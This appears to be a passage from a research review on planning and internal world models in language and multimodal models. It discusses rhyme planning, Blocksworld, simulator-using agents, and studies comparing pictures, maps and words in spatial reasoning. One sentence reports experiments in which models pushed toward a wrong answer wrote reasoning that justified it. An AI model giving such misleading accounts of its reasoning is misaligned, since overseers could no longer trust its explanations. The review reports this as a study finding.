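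Model size alone can't explain the pattern, since Llama-3 70B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-27B. Small models do seem to lack a stored rhyme, though. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tested four models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In the largest, Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced all the activity at the line break with activity from a poem that had a different rhyme. The model then produced the new rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the edit. The experiment was large enough to detect a rate of 1.4%.

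Jacopin also injected a feature for "around" at the line break in the same model. The next line began with "around" in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. For example, "Around the beach he soon found out" keeps the original rhyme with "about". Jacopin's earlier *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) had presented a similar experiment as a replication of the Anthropic result. A correction added in July explains that the edit had worked at the last token before the rhyme, where it can affect the rhyming word directly, rather than at the line break.

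Giving the model its last word in advance makes choosing a target trivial, so the task isolates the model's ability to write toward one. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) uses prompts that ask, for example, for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". For targets below 11 words, almost all of the model's sentences had exactly the right length. At 24 words, the median error was still below 4. The paper attributes this to "countdown" attention heads. Ending on a given word at the requested length is better evidence of sustained preparation than rhyming, because a model can usually leave preparing a rhyme until the last few words.

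### Planning on paper

Language models can also plan explicitly, by writing the plan out. Researchers have long tested this with Blocksworld, in which a robot hand rearranges stacks of blocks and can hold only one at a time. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) shows a typical prompt, which contains the formal rules, a solved example and a new problem. In the example, block 1 sits on block 4, which sits on block 2, while block 3 stands alone. The goal is to have block 2 on block 1 and block 4 on block 3. The shortest solution takes six actions:

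1. Lift block 1 off block 4.
2. Put block 1 on the table.
3. Lift block 4 off block 2.
4. Stack block 4 on block 3.
5. Pick up block 2.
6. Stack block 2 on block 1.

A program can check every step of a plan, so there is no dispute about whether the plan works. Early results were poor, and critics argued that language models could not plan. Maar and colleagues quote a 2024 argument that a system taking constant time per token can't be doing principled reasoning on its own. The argument applies best to a model that answers immediately. A model that writes out intermediate positions does another round of computation with every token, and can read its earlier steps instead of holding them all in its activations.

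By November 2025, frontier models had caught up with specialist planning software, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). Its Blocksworld problems had between 5 and 477 blocks, and the longest plan found by LAMA, the conventional planning program used for comparison, had 1,194 steps. The old claim that language models can't solve such problems is out of date. The April 2026 study of optimality applies a harder test, which is whether the models' plans are as short as possible.

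Blocksworld isn't a good test of whether a model has learned how the world works, because the prompt specifies exactly what each action requires and changes. The model has to apply these rules correctly many times in a row, which is difficult, but it doesn't have to discover them or infer a hidden state.

### Agents with a simulator to consult

An agent that is unsure what an action will do could try it in a simulator first. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026), in *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, gave nine vision-language models this option in four kinds of task: crossing a frozen lake, navigating a house, manipulating objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. At each step, the model could act for real or try an action in an exact copy of the environment. Because the simulator's predictions were accurate, any failure to benefit came from how the model used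 them.

| Model | Episodes in which it used the simulator | Success without simulator | Success with simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53% | 40% | 34% |
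| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22% | 37% | 33% |

Only the two GPT-5 models improved overall, and only slightly. GPT-5's gains came mainly from the two grid games, where its success rate rose from 77% to 89% in Frozen Lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. Requiring models to simulate before acting made average results worse on every task.

Many agents got stuck in loops, simulating and replanning without making progress. Agents also succeeded less often in episodes with more simulator calls, though harder episodes probably prompt more calls. For a separate set of questions about pictures, the simulator was a video generator, which GPT-5 never used. Models that did use it often tried to confirm a single guess. Qian and colleagues suggest that models should instead simulate several possibilities and compare them.

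Simulators did help the shopping agents described earlier, but the researchers had those agents look ahead only before a purchase. In Qian's main experiment, the agent had to judge for itself when looking ahead was worthwhile, and nobody had trained it to do so. The models tested are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the low usage rates may not hold for current ones.

Training can teach an agent to make forecasts of its own. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing the Future*, trained a model with 2 billion parameters to write down what it expected to happen and its chance of success before each action. When they taught it only the format, late in training, it produced plausible forecasts that had little to do with what followed. They got better results by first training it on many records of agents at work, with summaries of what happened next inserted before the actions.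 A final stage rewarded forecasts whose key points came true, and also scored the stated chance of success:

reward = I − (q − I)²

Here q is the stated chance, and I is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. An agent that states 80% gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. Over many attempts, it does best by stating its true chance of success. The full method beat the other training methods tested on search and mathematics tasks.

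A simulator can also improve an agent during training without being used when the agent acts. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) introduces language models that predict what an agent will see next in seven kinds of environment, including command-line terminals, websites and Android phones. Agents trained partly in these simulated environments did better than agents trained only in real ones. The models' predictions are modal in that they have the same format as the agent's input, such as the text on a terminal screen. But predicting that text can depend on facts the screen doesn't show. In one example, a computer has only 2 GB of free disk space, so a large software package should download normally and then fail while unpacking.

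### Long tasks and plans outside the network

Success at a long task shows that an agent had the necessary information, but not where the information was or what form it took. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, gives the example of an agent that turns left at a junction. It may have compared two routes, repeated a stored response, or followed a local rule. Comparing routes would require it to represent the one it didn't take, so Sion tried to read the unchosen route from a language model's activity.

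The planned test failed. A probe of the model's activity was right for 2% of pairs, while a baseline that used only the text and the model's choice was right for 19.5%. A follow-up also showed that a probe that can identify the chosen option may work out the other by elimination. In a redesigned test that prevented this, the probe scored 52.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. Sion points out that these results don't show that the model lacks such representations, because the probe may have been too weak to find them.

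Agents on long tasks can keep a plan in even more places. Suppose an agent has to move a company's records to a new database. It writes a list of steps to a file, completes one, runs a test, ticks the step off and rereads the list. The network only has to work out the next action from the list and the latest test result. The list records the order of the steps, the file system holds the current state, and the agent can use the tests to predict whether the new database will work. Another agent might keep much of this information in its activations and complete the task equally well.

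The navigation team in the first section also works this way, since its model of the ship's position is a pencil mark on a chart. If we count the files as part of the agent, the agent has an internal model that anyone can read, and that model is amodal by Grush's definition if it names the objects and their states. We learn little from this about the network that reads the files. In Rodionov's game experiments, for example, the strongest language model did almost as well with written notes as with a checked program.

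A written plan may also have little effect on what the agent does. Maar and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers pushed models towards a wrong answer, and the models wrote reasoning that justified it. Researchers can test a plan in a file as they would one in a network, by editing it. If someone swaps two steps in the database agent's list and the agent follows the new order, it was using the list. If it keeps to the old order, it may have another copy of the plan in its activations or in text it wrote earlier and can still read.

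## Do multimodal models reason better with pictures, maps or words?

Multimodal models take in images as well as text. They can work through a spatial problem in words, or write a map that lists objects and their positions, often as a grid or a set of coordinates. Some can also generate pictures of the intermediate steps and use them as further input. In Grush's terms, the pictures are modal and the map is amodal.

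Paper folding is a typical test. Suppose someone folds the right half of a square sheet over the left half, then folds the top half down over the bottom half. They cut a small triangle, pointing left, out of the bottom-left corner. How many triangles point left when the sheet is open again? Unfolding the top half copies the triangle across a horizontal crease, and the copy still points left. Unfolding the right half copies both triangles across a vertical crease, and these copies point right, so the answer is two. A map can record the same steps:

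| Stage | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Folded | – | – | points left | – |
| Top half unfolded | points left | – | points left | – |
| Right half unfolded | points left | points right | points left | points right |

A model that reasons with pictures would instead draw the sheet after each unfolding.

### Where pictures helped

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models*, proposed the visual superiority hypothesis. It holds that for tasks grounded in the physical world, generated pictures work better than verbal descriptions as a world model. Pictures carry more spatial detail, and they draw on knowledge that models gained from images and video. But drawing also has a cost, which Wu and colleagues express as a limit on the error in the final answer:

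answer error ≤ reasoning errors + world-modelling errors, each summed over the steps

Recording the state after each step can make the next step easier, which reduces the first term, but any mistake in the record adds to the second. A picture should therefore help most when the state is hard to track and the model draws it accurately.

To test this, Wu and colleagues fine-tuned versions of BAGEL, an open model that generates both text and images, on worked solutions in different formats. One version learned from solutions with pictures between the sentences, and another from solutions in words that never explicitly described the state. For some tasks, a third version wrote the state as coordinates or a grid of symbols. This third format is a map in the sense used here, though they call it verbal.

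Models did clearly better with pictures than with maps or words at paper folding and at working out the unseen side of a stack of cubes. They also did better with pictures than with words at following a series of changes to a scene of coloured objects, and at predicting which hole a bouncing ball would enter. No version of these two tasks had the model write out the state as a map, because models are bad at reading exact coordinates off an image. A good map might therefore have worked as well as pictures, even though loose verbal reasoning did not.

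On photographs of real rooms, reasoning with pictures improved accuracy on two of the six types of question. Accuracy rose from 46.5% to 60.9% on questions about where an object is relative to the camera, and from 37.3% to 54.4% on the same question about a region of the room. On the other four types, it fell by between 0.2 and 3.5 points.

Pictures gave no clear advantage in mazes or Sokoban, and in mazes the version that wrote down no positions did slightly better than the others. Wu and colleagues replaced every coordinate in the maze solutions with a placeholder, fine-tuned BAGEL on them, and trained a small network, called a probe, to read the missing coordinates from BAGEL's activity. This probe was almost always right, while the same probe on a network with random weights did no better than guessing. BAGEL was apparently already tracking its position, so writing or drawing it added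 little.

Prior knowledge seems to explain part of the pictures' success on other tasks. In paper folding, the version that drew pictures matched the version that wrote grids with less than a quarter as many training examples. In one example, the grid-writing version wrongly predicted that unfolding a sheet along a horizontal crease would make the copy of a right-pointing triangle point down. The picture-drawing version sometimes drew the correct unfolding even when the text next to it was wrong.

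On the cube task, more than half of the drawn views had the right shape, while the written grids were almost never right. The size of this gap is uncertain because the grids had to match the correct text exactly, whereas Gemini 3 Pro judged the pictures more leniently. There is stronger evidence that answers were more accurate with pictures. That advantage remained after reinforcement learning, which improved every format. BAGEL also wasn't unusually bad with words, since a similar model that can't draw did about equally well when trained on the same verbal solutions.

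These tasks were difficult for frontier models without special training. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27% on paper folding and 53% on the cubes, and GPT-5.1 scored 6% and 45%.

Picture generation has also improved greatly since BAGEL. *WorldCast* (Yan, Li et al., 2026) asked models to draw a series of future states, such as the stages of assembling an object, and used an AI judge to score the results out of 100. BAGEL scored 6.8, Nano Banana Pro 42.8, and GPT-Image-2.5 72.8. GPT-Image-2.5 worked with the language model GPT-6 Astra, so its score reflects verbal reasoning as well as drawing. Better pictures should reduce the second term in the formula, but *WorldCast* did not test whether drawing them helps a model answer questions.

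### Do the answers depend on the pictures?

Training on solutions with pictures could improve a model even if it ignores the pictures when it answers. Researchers have tested for this with interventions, mostly on models that produce a few latent vectors between stretches of text rather than finished images. Training moves these vectors closer to the features that an image encoder computes from a helpful picture.

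Viveiros, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* They replaced the latents with noise, zeros or features from an unrelated image, or made the model skip them. On two tests of visual perception, every model stayed within two points of its original accuracy under at least one of these replacements. One version of LanteRn scored 65% with its own latents and between 65% and 67% with each of the replacements. Supplying latents made from the correct picture barely helped.

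This is largely because the helpful picture in the training data was usually a crop of the original image, so it contained nothing the model couldn't already see. When Viveiros and colleagues blacked out that part of the original image during training, LanteRn learned to use the latents. It then scored 75% with correct latents and about 60% with uninformative ones.

LanteRn was also trained on a puzzle where the helpful picture shows something new. The model sees a Tetris-like shape before and after a rotation and must choose which of four pictures shows the same rotation applied to another shape.

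| Latents the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Made from the correct picture | 86% |
| The model's own | 33% |
| Made from another puzzle's picture | 30% |
| Noise | 26% |
| Zeros | 25% |

Guessing would get 25% right. The model had learned to use a good picture but couldn't produce one. The latents it produced itself were nearly identical from puzzle to puzzle, which Viveiros and colleagues call collapse. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (2026) found the same in three models, whose latents became more alike as they reasoned.

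*Mental Imagery That Matters* (Luo, Dugad and colleagues, 2026) compared the effects of editing pictures and editing words in solutions that four models had produced. The researchers removed, swapped or shuffled either the visual latents or the passages of text, then measured how much probability each model still assigned to its original answer. Editing the text usually lowered that probability more. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the training, which first makes the latents resemble a helpful picture and then rewards correct text, but at neither stage penalizes a model for ignoring the latents. They added a training term that pushes the model's predictions with the visual information away from its predictions without it. Average accuracy on nine tests rose to 13.5 points above the base model's. Because the new term directly rewards sensitivity to the visual information, the gain in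 accuracy is better evidence that the pictures are useful than the fact that edits now change the answers.

None of this refutes the visual superiority hypothesis. Wu and colleagues used drawn images instead of latents, and unfolding a sheet reveals things that the original picture doesn't show. According to Viveiros, a model has reason to use intermediate steps when they add such information. But Wu and colleagues mainly compared models trained on different formats, so their results can't separate the benefit of having the pictures from the benefit of training on them.

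Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a model, WM-VLM, that does seem to depend on its visual steps. They attached a small generating network to an existing vision-language model. They first trained the network to predict the image features that result from an instruction such as a rotation, then trained the whole model to answer questions using its own predictions. When they trained both skills together from the start, accuracy stayed near chance.

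They tested it on rotation puzzles like those above and built a version that used generated pixels instead of features. A text-only model trained on the same puzzles scored 48% on familiar kinds of shape and 46% on unfamiliar ones.

| What the model receives as visual steps | Familiar shapes | Unfamiliar shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Its own features | 88% | 75% |
| Its own features, shuffled | 82% | 73% |
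| Random features | 24% | 21% |
| Zeros | 14% | 15% |
| Its own pixels | 47% | 46% |
| White pixels | 49% | 47% |

The pixel version did not use its pictures and did no better than the text-only model. The feature version scored up to 39 points higher than the text-only model, and its score fell sharply without the features.

The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because strange inputs can disrupt a model that doesn't need the real ones. In Viveiros's experiments, replacing the latents in one version of the model Monet with zeros cut its score on one test from 76% to 41%, yet it scored 78% when it skipped the latents entirely. Giving WM-VLM well-formed features from the wrong puzzle would be a fairer test.

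Other evidence also suggests that WM-VLM uses its predicted features. On three-dimensional puzzles with familiar shapes, it answered correctly 99% of the time when those features were closest to the correct picture's, and 75% of the time otherwise. Harder puzzles might cause both worse predictions and more wrong answers, but this result and the large gain in accuracy together make a good case that the features matter.

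However, the vectors may help less as a picture than as a compact summary of the rotated shape that happens to be in an image encoder's format. Shuffling them did little harm, which Zha and colleagues attribute to each vector already carrying information about its position. On unfamiliar shapes, the model did best with only four vectors instead of the usual 361.

### Maps of what lies out of view

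Suppose four photographs, taken from the north, south, east and west, each show a plant with a different object beyond it. To name the object behind the camera in one photograph, a model has to find the photograph taken from the opposite side. *Spatial Mental Modeling from Limited Views* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced MindCube, a test with more than 21,000 questions of this general kind. GPT-5 scored 47.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 47.1%, where guessing gives about 32%. GPT-5 scored 93% when the camera only turned on the spot, but 34% when the photographs were taken around a central object.

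Wang and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, to produce different outputs before its answer. The map listed objects with their grid positions. The last column gives the share of maps in which every relation between objects was correct.

| Training | Accuracy | Fully correct maps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | – |
| Answers only | 52.7% | – |
| Words, then answer | 55.4% | – |
| Map, then answer | 54.3% | 45.5% |
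| Map, then words, then answer | 57.8% | 35.3% |
| Map, then words, then answer, with reinforcement learning added | 61.3% | 35.3% |

Accuracy rose from 37.8% to 57.8%, but training on questions and answers alone accounts for 15 of those 20 points. Adding a map to verbal reasoning raised accuracy by 2.4 points, or about 25 of the 1,050 test questions. The gain was 7.2 points when the training maps always listed the objects in the same spatial order.

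A model must also be able to use the map it is given. Before any training, Wang and colleagues replaced the photographs with a correct map, and the model's accuracy fell to 32.0%, about the same as guessing. Accuracy was 41.4% when the model could reason about the map in words before answering.

### Exploring and reporting a map

*Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that had to decide where to look, as an agent in an unfamiliar building would, whereas MindCube supplies the photographs. The study placed models in three connected rooms containing 12 objects. At each step a model could turn, move to an object or look around, and it had to report a map of what it had seen so far. It then answered questions about the layout. In one version the model received images, and in the other it received short descriptions, such as that a chair was near and to the front left.

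| | GPT-5.2, images | GPT-5.2, text | Gemini 3 Pro, images | Gemini 3 Pro, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on questions | 46% | 72% | 57% | 82% |
| Final map: positions | 42% | 75% | 63% | 76% |
| Final map: facing directions | 20% | 91% | 32% | 93% |
| Stability: positions | 56% | 68% | 62% | 68% |
| Stability: facing directions | 65% | 97% | 62% | 91% |

Stability is the share of checks in which the map's entry for a previously seen object got no worse from one step to the next. Three people who tried a few of the same scenes scored higher with images (96%) than with text (87%). Both models are about a year old, so newer models may score higher.

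Most of the gap in facing directions arises when the model first sees an object. GPT-5.2 recorded the facing direction of newly seen objects correctly 100% of the time from text but 34% of the time from images, and guessing among four directions would give 25%. The text evidently states the direction, so the model receives part of the state directly, much as the Sokoban and chess agents did. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how well models extract a state from images than of which format is better for reasoning once they have it.

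Scores fell further when the models had to explore for themselves. GPT-5.2 scored 46% on the image questions after its own exploration, compared with 57% when it received the record of a simple scripted explorer. The script took about nine steps, while the models took 14 or more and still missed things.

The researchers also moved or turned four objects after the first exploration and had the models look again. GPT-5.2 kept the old facing direction for 69% of the turned objects when working from images, compared with 6% when working from text. Gemini 3 Pro did so for 51% and 8%. Zhang and colleagues call this belief inertia. Some of it may be due to poor perception, since a model that can't tell which way a chair is facing has little basis for updating the direction it recorded.

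### Is the written map the one the model uses?

When asked to write a map, a model might write out a representation it already had, or it might build a new one from the text and images still in its context. If it builds a new one, we could learn little from the map's errors about how the model normally answers.

When Zhang and colleagues gave the two models the true map, both scored about 95%. So a map in this format contains nearly everything needed to answer the questions, and these models can use it, which the small untrained model on MindCube could not. But when the models had to write their own map before answering, they did slightly worse than when they answered directly. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' internal beliefs are richer than the maps they write.

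The result also fits another explanation. A model asked where the lamp is relative to the sofa could go back to the two or three observations that mention them and work out just that relation. It would then have no overall map to report, and writing one would only create more chances for error.

When the written map of a scene was better, the answers about that scene tended to be better too, with correlations of 0.57 and 0.65 for images and 0.42 and 0.47 for text. The maps are therefore useful for diagnosis, but the correlations don't show that the model used them to answer, because a scene that is hard to see would make both the map and the answers worse.

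The stability scores have a similar problem. The model writes a new map at every step, and the researchers ran these models with a setting that makes the output partly random. If the errors in an object's position were random each time, the new entry would be worse than the last about half the time, and the score would be near 50%. So a score of 56% could mean that the model's belief is decaying, or that its belief is steady and its reports are noisy. Asking for the map several times at the same step would show how much of the variation comes from the reporting.

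Editing the map would show whether the model reads it, as with a written plan. To test whether the map matches a representation the model was already using, researchers would have to edit the model's internal activity, as they did with Othello-GPT, and check whether the written map and the direct answers change together.

The MindCube results suggest that a model can get better at writing maps without getting better at answering questions. Wang and colleagues trained their model to write a map and then answer immediately. Listing the objects in a fixed order raised the share of fully correct maps from 46% to 89%, but accuracy on the questions stayed at 54%.
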